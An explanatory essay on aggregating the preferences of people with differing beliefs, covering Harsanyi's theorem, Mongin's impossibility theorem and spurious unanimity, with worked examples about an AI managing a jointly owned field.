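# Combining the Preferences of People Who Hold Different Beliefs: The Pareto Impossibility and What It Means for AI

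## Combining preferences when everyone has the same beliefs

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining several people's rankings of the available options into one ranking that a single decision-maker can act on. Economists have mostly studied it for governments and whole societies, but it also arises for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works for more than one person. The system's principals (the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts) may want different things, and they may also hold different beliefs about what is true. Both differences matter when the results of a choice are uncertain, because a person's preferences then depend on what she expects as well as what she wants. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) solved the case in which only the wants differ, using a weighted sum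 of everyone's utilities. Forty years later, Philippe Mongin proved that this solution generally fails when beliefs differ too.

### What people want and what they think is true

Suppose Ada and her brother Ben own a field together and ask an AI to run it. Ada wants to plant beans, and Ben would rather keep the field as pasture. The AI cannot tell from this why they disagree. Ben may care less for beans than Ada does, or he may like them just as much but expect a dry summer that will kill them.

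Decision theorists use a few terms to separate beliefs from tastes. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as a wet summer or a dry one. An *outcome* is what someone ends up with, such as a full bean crop. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. For example, planting beans gives a full crop if the summer is wet and a failed crop if it is dry, while keeping the pasture gives pasture either way. A person's *belief*, written p, assigns a probability to each state. Her *taste*, written u, is a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes she likes better. Someone who follows *subjective expected utility* ranks acts by the average of her own utility, weighted by her own probabilities.

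Say Ada puts the chance of a wet summer at 60%, and her utilities are 10 for a full bean crop, 5 for pasture and 0 for a failed crop. Beans are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to her and pasture is worth 5, so she prefers beans. If her probability of a wet summer falls to 40%, beans are worth only 4, and she tells the AI to choose pasture. She gives the same instruction if her probability stays at 60% but her utility for pasture rises from 5 to 7.

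The standard justification for assigning people such numbers is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, a person whose preferences over acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and her preferences determine her probabilities uniquely. They do not determine her utilities uniquely, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any of her choices. Ada's 10, 5 and 0 could as well be 100, 50 and 0. The theory also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, sets aside the complications that arise when it is not.

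Savage's theorem covers what economists call uncertainty, where the probabilities are not given, as in a horse race. Harsanyi worked with what they call risk, where the probabilities are given, as in roulette. The older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also deals with risk, and in it people rank *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

### Respecting unanimity

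An AI that acts for Ada and Ben needs a group ranking, and the least it should do, one would think, is to follow them where they agree. This is the Pareto principle, and it comes in three forms:

- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one act to another, so does the group.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference holds, and in addition the group prefers the first act to the second whenever nobody prefers the second and at least one person strictly prefers the first.

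If a group maximises expected utility and satisfies weak Pareto, it must also satisfy Pareto indifference, as long as there is at least one pair of options that everyone strictly ranks the same way. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers the objection that Pareto indifference is pointless for an AI serving many people, since the AI harms nobody by preferring one of two options when its principals don't care. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more.) The post concedes that a mere tie-break is harmless but argues that a strong preference of the AI's own can do harm. Suppose neither Ada nor Ben cares whether the barn is red or green, but the AI's utility function gives green a little extra. Because the AI maximises expected utility, it would accept some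 small increase in the risk of a failed crop to get a green barn. Ada and Ben both strictly prefer to avoid that risk, so the AI breaches weak Pareto as well.

The principle also has two versions that differ in timing. The *ex ante* version applies to people's preferences over acts, before the uncertainty is resolved. The *ex post* version applies to their preferences over the outcomes that result in each state. Suppose two people can share some proceeds in either of two ways. They can toss a fair coin for everything, which leaves the winner with a value of 10 and the loser with 0, or each can take a modest share for certain, which each values at 4. Before the toss, both prefer the coin, since an even chance of 10 is worth 5. Afterwards, however the coin lands, the loser would rather have had the modest share. The *ex ante* principle therefore requires the group to choose the coin, while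 the *ex post* principle allows either option. Harsanyi's theorem uses the *ex ante* principle, and from here on "Pareto" means that version unless the text says otherwise.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that each maximises expected utility. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms. And the group respects the Pareto principle. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, up to a constant:

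W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The signs of the weights depend on the version of the Pareto principle. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarizes the results that John Weymark collected in 1991. Pareto indifference alone yields the weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so the group could count a person's gain as a loss. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive. An intermediate condition, which requires the group to find one option at least as good as another whenever everyone does, rules out negative weights but allows zeros.

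The proof works because expected utility is a probability-weighted sum over the outcomes of a gamble, and the Pareto principle lets us add across people in the same way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version for two people that needs almost no mathematics. In a numerical example of it, the worst thing Ada can receive scores 0 and the best scores 1, and likewise for Ben. Something scores 0.6 for Ada if she is indifferent between having it and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst. The group's scale runs from 0, where both get their worst, to 1, where both get their best. Suppose the group gives 0.3 to the case where Ada gets her best and Ben his worst, and 0.7 to the reverse. What must it give to the case where Ada gets something she scores at 0.6 and Ben gets something he scores at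 0.5?

If Ben gets his worst outcome whatever happens, he is indifferent between Ada having her gift and Ada taking the 60% gamble that she finds equally good. Ada is indifferent too, so by Pareto indifference the group is as well, and it must value "Ada's gift, Ben's worst" at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. By the same reasoning, it values "Ben's gift, Ada's worst" at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

We can find the unknown value by comparing two gambles on a fair coin toss. In the first, heads gives both people their gifts and tails gives both their worst outcomes. In the second, heads gives Ada her gift and Ben his worst outcome, and tails does the opposite. Each person has an even chance of their gift in either gamble, so both people are indifferent, and the group must be too. Half the unknown value therefore equals half of 0.18 plus half of 0.35, so the unknown value is 0.53. This equals 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5,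 a weighted sum of the two scores. The same steps work for any other gifts.

This proof assumes that anything Ada can receive can be combined with anything Ben can receive. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, and he made it explicit only in 1992. The theorem holds without it. Each lottery gives each person an expected utility, and under Pareto indifference the group's valuation can depend only on the list of these numbers. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages their lists and also averages the group's valuations, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves that way. Without the assumption, however, the weights may not be unique. If Ada and Ben had identical tastes, for example, any split of the weight between them would produce the same group ranking. The weights are unique up to a common factor if, for each person,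 there are two lotteries between which only she has a preference.

### The field, with weights

The field example now has a third option, barley, which does better in a dry summer. Ada and Ben both think a wet summer is 60% likely. The table gives their utilities for the outcomes of each act and the resulting expected utilities.

| Act | If wet (Ada, Ben) | If dry (Ada, Ben) | Ada's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
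|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 10, 4 | 0, 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Pasture | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Barley | 2, 5 | 8, 10 | 4.4 | 7 |

With equal weights the totals are 8.4 for beans, 11 for pasture and 11.4 for barley, so the AI plants barley. If Ada's weight is twice Ben's, pasture is best with 16, against 15.8 for barley and 14.4 for beans. If it is four times Ben's, beans are best. Each of the three acts is best for some positive weights, and the theorem does not determine which weights are right. It does exclude some acts, such as renting the field to a neighbour, which has a utility of 4 for Ada and 5 for Ben and is worse than pasture under any positive weights, as strong Pareto requires.

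The order of adding and averaging also makes no difference. The AI can work out each person's expected utility and add the two, as above, which is the *ex ante* method. Or it can use the *ex post* method, first adding the utilities for each outcome (for barley, 7 if wet and 18 if dry) and then taking the expectation, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 18, which is again 11.4. With shared probabilities, the two methods rank acts the same way.

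Departing from the weighted sum can lead to a choice that everyone likes less. Suppose the AI, out of concern for whoever does worse, maximises the expected value of the lower of the two utilities. It values the earlier coin toss at 0, because somebody always ends up with nothing, and the modest shares at 4. It therefore picks the shares, although Ada and Ben would both rather toss the coin.

Not everyone takes this as a point against the AI. Mongin and Pivato trace a long egalitarian dispute over the theorem, in which the best-known objection is Peter Diamond's, from 1967. If one indivisible prize must go to Ada or to Ben, an equally weighted sum is the same whether the AI gives it to Ada outright or tosses a coin for it, and many people think the coin is fairer. A group that prefers the coin has to give up Independence, an axiom of expected utility under which adding the same chance of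 a third outcome to two options never changes their order. Diamond's example is a real objection to the theorem's requirement that the group follow expected utility, but it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the weather.

Choosing the weights is a more practical difficulty, because Ben's utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing his weight by ten would not change the ranking. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone decides how Ada's units compare with Ben's. One convention sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at the same number. The table happens to fit this convention, since both scales run from 0 to 10, but nothing in Harsanyi's premises supports it over others.

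Harsanyi regarded the weighted sum as an argument for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities record how people rank gambles and need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the argument needs a further premise, that each extra unit of well-being adds the same amount of utility. If each extra unit adds less than the last, the same theorem supports a view that favours the worse off. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) also calls the parallel with utilitarianism debatable. This matters less for the AI in the field than for moral philosophy. The AI needs a consistent ranking that respects what its principals agree on, and the weighted sum provides one whatever the utilities measure, though whoever sets the weights will want to know what they are comparing.

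### Where the shared probabilities come in

The assumption that everyone has the same beliefs is easy to miss because it is built into the lotteries that people rank, whose probabilities are already specified. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that using this framework for a whole society presupposes that its members agree on the probabilities of every lottery. That is harmless for a roulette wheel, but Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, cite decisions about climate change, pandemics and macroeconomic policy as cases where it is unclear how to assign precise probabilities.

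In the proof, the assumption does its work at the coin toss. Ada and Ben were both indifferent between the two gambles because each took heads and tails to be equally likely, and the group then used the same one-half in its own calculation. In the field, it does its work in the algebra. Write a and b for Ada's and Ben's weights. The group's value for barley is the sum of four terms, one for each person in each state, and they collapse into two:

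0.6 × (a × 2 + b × 5) + 0.4 × (a × 8 + b × 10)

The terms in brackets represent the group's tastes, and the numbers in front of them are the group's beliefs. We can factor out the 0.6 only because it multiplies both Ada's utility and Ben's. If Ada thought a wet summer 60% likely and Ben thought it 30% likely, there would be no common number to factor out. Mongin's impossibility theorem starts from this kind of disagreement.

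## The impossibility theorem for people with different beliefs

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an example in which averaging, the obvious way to combine different beliefs and tastes, fails. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl adapts it to two people, Alice and Bob, who must choose together between two options, say a road and a railway. Either of two states may hold. The table gives each person's probability for the first state, their utility for each option in each state, and the resulting expected utilities. The last row treats the average of Alice and Bob as if it were a person.

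| | Chance of state 1 | Road (state 1, state 2) | Railway (state 1, state 2) | Expected utility of road | Expected utility of railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 70% | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 45% | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the railway, but an AI that maximised expected utility using the average of their probabilities and the average of their utilities would build the road.

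One bad result from equal averaging doesn't show that other weights would fail. If the AI gave Bob nearly all the weight, it would choose the railway, as both of them want. It is harder to tell whether any weights, or any other method, would respect everything Alice and Bob agree on for every pair of acts they might face.

### From separate averaging to any method at all

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures in which a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values depend only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal, meaning that no available option would suit everyone better. They proved that any such procedure must combine beliefs dictatorially, with the group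 taking its probabilities from one member.

A group might avoid the impossibility by letting its probabilities depend on what its members want as well as on what they expect. That would be a strange way to make a forecast, but Hylland and Zeckhauser's result doesn't show that it would fail, because their assumptions exclude it.

Later work closed the loophole by taking one particular set of people, each with a belief and a taste, and asking which group rankings follow subjective expected utility and respect their agreements, however the group arrives at them. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish answered this question for two people in 1989. If the two differ in their beliefs, and their tastes are neither the same nor exact opposites, the only group rankings that respect their shared strict preferences are the two people's own. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*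 gives a closely related two-person result.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) extended the analysis to any number of people, using Savage's axioms. It also showed that beliefs alone can be combined, since a group that respects its members' shared judgements about which events are more likely can use a weighted average of their probabilities. Harsanyi had already shown that tastes alone can be combined, so the difficulty appears only when the group must combine both at once.

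### What Mongin proved

The theorem assumes that each person follows subjective expected utility and that the group does too, with a single belief and a single taste of its own. The abstract of an earlier version, Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, divides the results according to the form of the Pareto principle:

- Suppose the group satisfies Pareto indifference, or satisfies weak Pareto when there is some minimal agreement among its members. If the members' beliefs are affinely independent, there is a taste dictator, whose utility function the group shares. If their tastes are affinely independent, there is a belief dictator, whose probabilities the group shares.
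- Suppose instead that the group satisfies strong Pareto, again with minimal agreement. If beliefs are affinely independent, no group ranking meets the conditions unless all the tastes are identical. If tastes are affinely independent, none does unless all the beliefs are identical.

If beliefs and tastes are both independent, the first result gives an overall dictator, a single person from whom the group takes both.

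A set of beliefs is *affinely independent* if nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', even when some of the weights may be negative. For two people, this just means that their beliefs differ. For three or more, it is a stronger condition. Suppose Ada thinks a wet summer 60% likely, Ben thinks it 30% likely, and Cleo thinks it 40% likely. All three differ, but their beliefs are not independent, because Cleo's is one third of Ada's plus two thirds of Ben's. Three beliefs over only two states can never be independent, which is why Mongin's version for finitely many states assumes at least as many states as people. Independence is usually easy to satisfy. If the states also described the price of beans and the date of the first frost, it would fail only if Cleo's probabilities were the same mixture of Ada's and Ben's for every combination of weather, price and frost.

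A set of tastes is affinely independent if nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. Mongin gives an equivalent test that is easier to picture. For each person, there must be two lotteries where she prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Ada and Ben pass this test. Ada is indifferent between pasture and an even chance of a full or failed bean crop, both worth 5 to her, while Ben values the pasture at 6 and the gamble at 2. Ben is indifferent between a full bean crop and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of pasture and a one-third chance of a failed bean crop, both worth 4 to him, while Ada much prefers the full crop.

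*Minimal agreement* means that there is at least one pair of options that everyone strictly ranks the same way. Without such a pair, weak Pareto excludes nothing. In the finite version, the condition follows from independence, so it needs no separate assumption. When tastes are independent, there is a pair of lotteries that Ada ranks strictly and Ben is indifferent between, and another pair that Ben ranks strictly and Ada is indifferent between. Both people then strictly prefer an even chance of the two better lotteries to an even chance of the two worse ones.

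Mongin considers one set of people at a time, with fixed beliefs and tastes, so a *dictator* in this theorem is someone whose belief or taste the group must share in that particular case. A rule could follow Ada's view in one dispute and Ben's in the next, but within each dispute the other person's view has no effect on what the group does. Pareto indifference alone also permits an *inverse* dictator, because a group that reversed all of Ada's preferences would still be indifferent whenever she was. Weak Pareto rules this out.

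Even dictatorship violates strong Pareto. Suppose the AI copies Ada's preferences exactly, and Ada doesn't care what colour the barn is but Ben wants it red. Strong Pareto requires the AI to prefer red, because one person wants it and nobody objects, but the AI is indifferent because Ada is.

### A proof for finitely many states

Savage's axioms need infinitely many states, because they let one divide any event into parts of any relative probability. Mongin's version for finitely many states uses a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. In this framework, an act's result in a given state can be a lottery with known probabilities. For instance, if the summer is wet, planting beans might give a 90% chance of a full crop and a 10% chance of blight. Everyone agrees on the chances within each lottery but may disagree about how likely each state is.

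Harsanyi's reasoning still applies here, because mixing two acts averages each person's expected utilities even when people disagree about the weather. Under Pareto indifference, the group's valuation of acts is therefore again a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant. But the group must also have a single belief p₀ and a single taste u₀, and there may be no such pair whose expected utility matches the weighted sum.

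To check whether it does, choose some outcome z and set everyone's utility for it, including the group's, to zero. This changes nobody's choices. Now consider an act that gives outcome x in state s and z in every other state. Person i's expected utility for it is just pᵢ(s)uᵢ(x). The weighted sum then becomes

p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x)

and this must hold for every state s and every outcome x.

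Each side forms a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. On the left, each row is the group's list of utilities multiplied by the group's probability for that state. The rows are proportional to each other, which means the table has *rank one*. The right-hand side is a sum of such tables, one for each person, and usually does not have rank one.

With two people, the row for state s on the right is a₁p₁(s) times the first person's list of utilities plus a₂p₂(s) times the second's. The rows must be multiples of each other, and if the tastes are independent, this requires the ratio between a₁p₁(s) and a₂p₂(s) to be the same in every state. If both weights are non-zero, the ratio between p₁(s) and p₂(s) must also be the same in every state, and since each person's probabilities add up to one, the two beliefs are identical. So if the beliefs differ, one weight is zero,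 and the group's table is a multiple of the other person's.

For more people, the two halves of the theorem need slightly different arguments. Take independent tastes first. Adding up the equation over all states gives u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x). Substituting this for u₀(x) on the left and collecting terms gives

a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + aₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(x) = 0

When tastes are independent, this can hold only if every coefficient is zero. Each person therefore has either zero weight or exactly the group's belief. The group isn't indifferent among all options, so somebody has a non-zero weight, and that person is the belief dictator. Under strong Pareto, every weight is positive, so everyone must have the group's belief.

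If beliefs are independent, choose an outcome x* that the group doesn't value at zero and divide the original equation for x* by u₀(x*). The group's belief is then a combination c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ of the individual beliefs, where each cᵢ is aᵢuᵢ(x*)/u₀(x*). Putting this back into the equation gives

[c₁u₀(x) − a₁u₁(x)]p₁(s) + … + [cₙu₀(x) − aₙuₙ(x)]pₙ(s) = 0

and independence makes every bracket zero. Everyone with a non-zero weight therefore has a taste that is some multiple of the group's. Weak Pareto excludes negative weights, and the numbers cᵢ add up to one, so at least one of them is positive. The taste of the person it belongs to is the same as the group's apart from the choice of units, and she is the taste dictator. Under strong Pareto everyone has a non-zero weight, so all the tastes are multiples of one another. The multiples are positive if there is at least one pair of outcomes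 that everyone strictly ranks the same way.

If everyone's tastes are identical, the "dictatorship" is harmless. The group adopts the shared taste, and its belief can be a weighted average of the individual beliefs, a method statisticians call *linear pooling*. An AI can satisfy even strong Pareto this way when it works for several people who want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it.

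### An example with two people

Suppose person 1 thinks that state 1 has an 80% chance and state 2 a 20% chance, and person 2 thinks the reverse. There are three outcomes, x, y and z. Person 1 values only x, at 1, and person 2 values only y, also at 1. With equal weights, the right-hand side of the equation gives the group these values for getting x or y in each state:

| | Outcome x | Outcome y |
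|---|---|---|
| In state 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| In state 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The group values x four times as highly as y in state 1 and y four times as highly as x in state 2, so it has no single taste. The columns show that it has no single belief either, because it treats state 1 as four times as likely as state 2 when x is at stake and a quarter as likely when y is.

Changing the weights doesn't help. With weights a and b, the first row becomes 0.8a and 0.2b, and the second becomes 0.2a and 0.8b. Two rows of two numbers are proportional only if the products along the diagonals are equal. Here the products are 0.64ab and 0.04ab, which are equal only if a or b is zero.

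The conflict shows up in a choice between two acts. Act F gives x in state 1 and y in state 2, and act G gives y in state 1 and x in state 2. Persons 1 and 2 both value F at 0.8 and G at 0.2. Act F′ is a slightly worse version of F that, in each state, has a 10% chance of giving z instead. Both people value F′ at 0.72 and strongly prefer it to G. A group that averages their beliefs and tastes gives each state a probability of 0.5 and values x and y at 0.5 each. It values G at 0.5 and F′ at 0.45, so it chooses G.

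Using person 1's probabilities with person 2's taste gives a worse result, even if person 1 is the better forecaster. The group would then care only about y and think state 1 80% likely, so it would value F at 0.2 and G at 0.8. It would strongly prefer G, which both members strongly reject.

Much smaller disagreements cause the same problem. In the field example, if Ada puts the chance of a wet summer at 60% and Ben puts it at 30%, an AI that weights them equally values a full bean crop at 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2 if the summer is wet and 0.4 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.8 if it is dry. It values pasture at 4.8 and 6.2. A bean crop is worth 50% more than pasture in a wet summer, but only about 10% more in a dry one. The AI would also bet as if the chance of a wet summer were 51% when the prize was a bean crop and 44% when the prize was pasture.

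### Extra people can remove the conflict

The example fails because of pairings that nobody holds. Multiplying the sum of the two beliefs by the sum of the two tastes gives four terms:

(p₁ + p₂)(u₁ + u₂) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₁u₂ + p₂u₁

The first two terms each combine one person's belief with that same person's taste. The third combines person 1's belief with person 2's taste, and the fourth combines person 2's belief with person 1's taste. A group with one belief and one taste needs all four terms, but the society supplies only the first two.

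We now add two people who hold the missing pairings of belief and taste. Person 3 has person 1's belief but values only y, and person 4 has person 2's belief but values only x. If all four have equal weight, every entry in the table becomes 1. For example, the value of x in state 1 is 0.8 from person 1 plus 0.2 from person 4. The rows are now proportional, so the group has a coherent belief, which gives each state an even chance, and a coherent taste, which values x and y equally. None of the four has this belief or this taste, so there is no dictator. Since all four weights are positive, the group even satisfies strong Pareto.

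The newcomers solve the problem by preferring G to F, which breaks the unanimity that averaging violated. Person 3 prefers G because she wants y and expects state 1. Person 4, who wants x and expects state 2, also prefers G.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because four people with only two beliefs and two tastes among them fail both independence conditions. Mongin acknowledged in 1995 that solutions other than dictatorship may exist without those conditions. This raises the question of whether real groups are more like the pair or the four.

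Even in a society with all four types, the escape depends on the weights. The sum has a single belief and taste only if the total weight of the first type times that of the second equals the total weight of the third type times that of the fourth. Suppose 40 people are like person 1, 40 like person 2, ten like person 3, and ten like person 4. If everyone has equal weight, the products are 1,600 and 100, so the group ranking does not reflect a single belief and taste. One remedy is to count each of the twenty unusual people four times as much as anyone else. They would get this extra weight because their combinations of belief and taste make the group ranking consistent, regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose.

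Some societies have no suitable weights. In the two-state example with varying degrees of belief and taste, suppose that whoever cares more about x relative to y also thinks state 1 more likely. Then every pair of people moves the table away from rank one in the same direction, and no set of positive weights can cancel this. A compromise requires some pairs in which the person who cares more about x thinks state 1 less likely. Such pairs are probably uncommon in many real disputes, because people tend to make forecasts that favor their interests. A fishing community that wants a larger quota is likely to think that fish are plentiful, while conservationists who want a smaller one are likely to think that they are scarce.

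Describing the world in more detail makes the escape harder. With S states and N outcomes, a table of rank one has to satisfy (S − 1)(N − 2) separate equations. Two states and three outcomes give a single equation, which four people can satisfy. Ten states and ten outcomes give 72, and only the weights can be adjusted to satisfy them. A country of millions might have weights that work, though solving equations would be a strange way to decide whose interests count. For a family, a company board or any other small set of principals whose beliefs and tastes have no special relationship, no weights will work except those that make one person a dictator. With only two principals, there is no escape if their beliefs differ at all and their tastes are independent.

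### Which requirement to give up

Since the premises conflict, a group whose members differ in this way must drop one of the premises. It can stop maximising expected utility with one belief and one taste, or it can sometimes overrule its members when they all agree. The example with F and G shows what the group gives up in each case.

If an AI keeps the Pareto principle and ranks acts by adding up the two people's expected utilities, it values the damaged F at 1.44 and G at 0.4, so it chooses F, as both people want. It is also indifferent between having x for certain and having y for certain, because each gives one person a utility of 1. By its own ranking of outcomes, then, G gives something worth 1 in either state, while the damaged F gives only a 90% chance of something worth 1. The AI has chosen an act that it considers worse in every state, and it will want to switch to G once it learns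 the state. An AI that averages the two people's beliefs and tastes avoids this mistake, but only by choosing G when both people prefer F.

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe this as a clash between two kinds of dominance. *Pareto dominance* holds when one act is better according to every person, and *statewise dominance* when it is better in every state. They don't think either should always win, and they give an example in which many readers will favour Pareto dominance. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child values an option by the years they would study, and thinks their own chance of doing better is only one third. The eight-year option is therefore worth about 2.7 years to each, and both prefer the certain three.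 But the father's total is 8 years against 6 whichever child does better, so the eight-year option is statewise dominant. Barring a tie, one child must do better, yet the children's probabilities add up to only two thirds, so at least one of them is too pessimistic. This weakens the example, because a father who knew which one might reasonably give that child's preference less weight.

Their own proposal weakens both requirements, so that the group must prefer one act to another only when it is better for every person and also in every state. The resulting rule mixes the sum of people's expected utilities with an expected utility based on the group's own belief and taste. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because neither requirement holds in full. Ceron and Vergopoulos also show that fully restoring either requirement means abandoning the other, unless people have essentially the same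 beliefs, which confirms the conflict in a different framework.

In 1997, Mongin reported that most authors would give up the Pareto principle, usually because they think rationality requires maximising expected utility and a group, like a person, shouldn't be irrational. He pointed out that this argument needs further support. Savage's axioms are meant to describe a rational individual, and someone still has to show that a ranking built from many people's preferences should obey them, since a committee has no beliefs of its own to keep consistent and perhaps doesn't need any.

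The argument is stronger when a single decision-maker uses the ranking. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin's example is an insurer who consults a panel of experts before deciding whether to market a new policy. Because the insurer has her own choices to make, it seems natural to hold her to the same standards as the experts. An AI that runs a field for Ada and Ben is in much the same position, since it acts repeatedly and has to deal with the combined effect of its choices. Mongin expressed a "highly qualified" preference for relaxing the Pareto principle. Part of his case concerns why people agree and doesn't depend on the group's rationality. Persons 1 and 2 both want F, but one wants it because she expects state 1 and the other because he expects state 2.

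## When people agree for incompatible reasons

Mongin called agreements like this one *spurious unanimity*, because people rank two options in the same order but for reasons that contradict each other. He introduced the term in a 1997 conference paper that went unpublished for almost two decades. Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

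### The bridge and the duel

In Mongin's main example, a river separates a poor country, with centuries-old traditions of handicraft and farming, from a neighbour that has modernised quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of the poor country want one. One camp wants the bridge because it thinks the old way of life is backward and expects a flood of products, people and techniques to end it within a generation. The other camp loves the old way of life and thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen. It wants the bridge because it expects a little more convenience for the poor and no harm to that way of life. Mongin thinks the organisation should give this agreement no weight.

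Mongin assumes that people are reflective, can state their reasons and maximise expected utility, so the problem is how reasons are distributed across the population, not irrationality in either camp. It also differs from strategic voting, where voters sometimes elect a candidate unanimously although some of them prefer a rival. The Pareto principle doesn't apply there because it concerns preferences, and only the votes agree. Agreement can also come from shared ignorance, for example if both camps overlooked how the bridge would redirect trade. Their reasons would then be incomplete but could still be compatible. In Mongin's example, whichever forecast is right, one camp loses its reason for wanting the bridge.

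Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who can fight a duel or call it off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who thinks he will win with probability p values the duel at p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he wants to fight only if p is more than 5/6. If each man thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each values the duel at 0.4 and both want it. But only one of them can win, so no single belief can give both men more than a 5/6 chance, and if they shared a belief, at least one would back down. If we weight the two men equally, the duel's total utility is −4 whoever wins.

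### How to construct such agreements

Mongin gives a general recipe. Find an event E that Ada thinks more likely than not and Ben thinks less likely than not, and two outcomes c and d such that Ada prefers c and Ben prefers d. One act gives c if E happens and d if it doesn't, and the other act swaps the two. Someone with probability p for E and utility function u values the first act above the second by

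(2p − 1) × (u(c) − u(d))

Both factors are positive for Ada and negative for Ben, so the product is positive for each of them. They agree on the act because they disagree about the sign of both factors. Acts F and G in the previous section had this form, with x and y as the two outcomes.

The recipe works even when Ada and Ben don't disagree strongly about the weather. Suppose Ada thinks a wet summer 40% likely and Ben thinks it 20% likely, so both expect a dry one. They also agree that a spinner has a 25% chance of landing on red whatever the weather. Let E be the event that the summer is wet, or that it is dry and the spinner lands on red. Ada's probability for E is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, and Ben's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40, so only Ada thinks E more likely than not. Savage's axioms guarantee that there are always events that can be used in place of the spinner, so any difference in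 beliefs is enough.

A small difference in tastes is also enough. Suppose Ada and Ben both like a full crop best (utility 10) and a failed crop least (utility 0), but pasture is worth 5 to Ada and 8 to Ben. Ada then prefers a gamble with a 60% chance of a full crop and a 40% chance of a failed crop to pasture, while Ben prefers pasture. The gamble and the pasture can serve as c and d.

Two people who differ in both their beliefs and their values have infinitely many spurious agreements, in which they prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. The impossibility theorem depends on these agreements. Mongin points out that its proof applies the Pareto principle to a genuine agreement and then to a spurious one, and that the proof fails if we disallow the spurious one. This suggests restricting the principle, as Gilboa and colleagues do, rather than abandoning it.

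The construction doesn't show how common spurious agreements are in practice. In Savage's theory, people rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody could offer them, such as one in which a spinner determines whether Ada's beans grow.

### Mongin's argument

Mongin's case against the Pareto principle concerns an *observer*, his word for any person or institution that ranks options on society's behalf. It has three premises:

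1. The observer should have reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the alternative.
2. People's preferences between the two options do not, by themselves, give the observer such a reason.
3. The observer can draw reasons only from people's preferences and from their reasons for those preferences.

If these premises are true, the observer has only people's reasons to go on. The two camps' reasons for the bridge contradict each other, and the third premise rules out any further principle for choosing between them. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige the observer to favour or oppose the bridge. Unlike the usual argument from the impossibility theorem, this one doesn't assume that the observer must maximise expected utility.

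The premise that the observer needs reasons is plausible for an official who spends public money, but less so for someone who only carries out instructions. A bank can transfer the payment for a house without a view on whether the buyer should want the house. If an AI acts for its principals in the same way, Mongin's argument doesn't apply to it, and what matters is whether the principals were entitled to give the instruction.

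The premise about bare preferences is the most disputable. Mongin argues that many preferences only express tastes, which carry little authority. Preferring reading to exercise doesn't give someone a good reason to skip exercise or a claim to more public money for libraries. Tastes don't gain authority when everyone shares them. Preferences can also diverge from welfare, as when a smoker prefers to go on smoking although she would be better off overall if she stopped.

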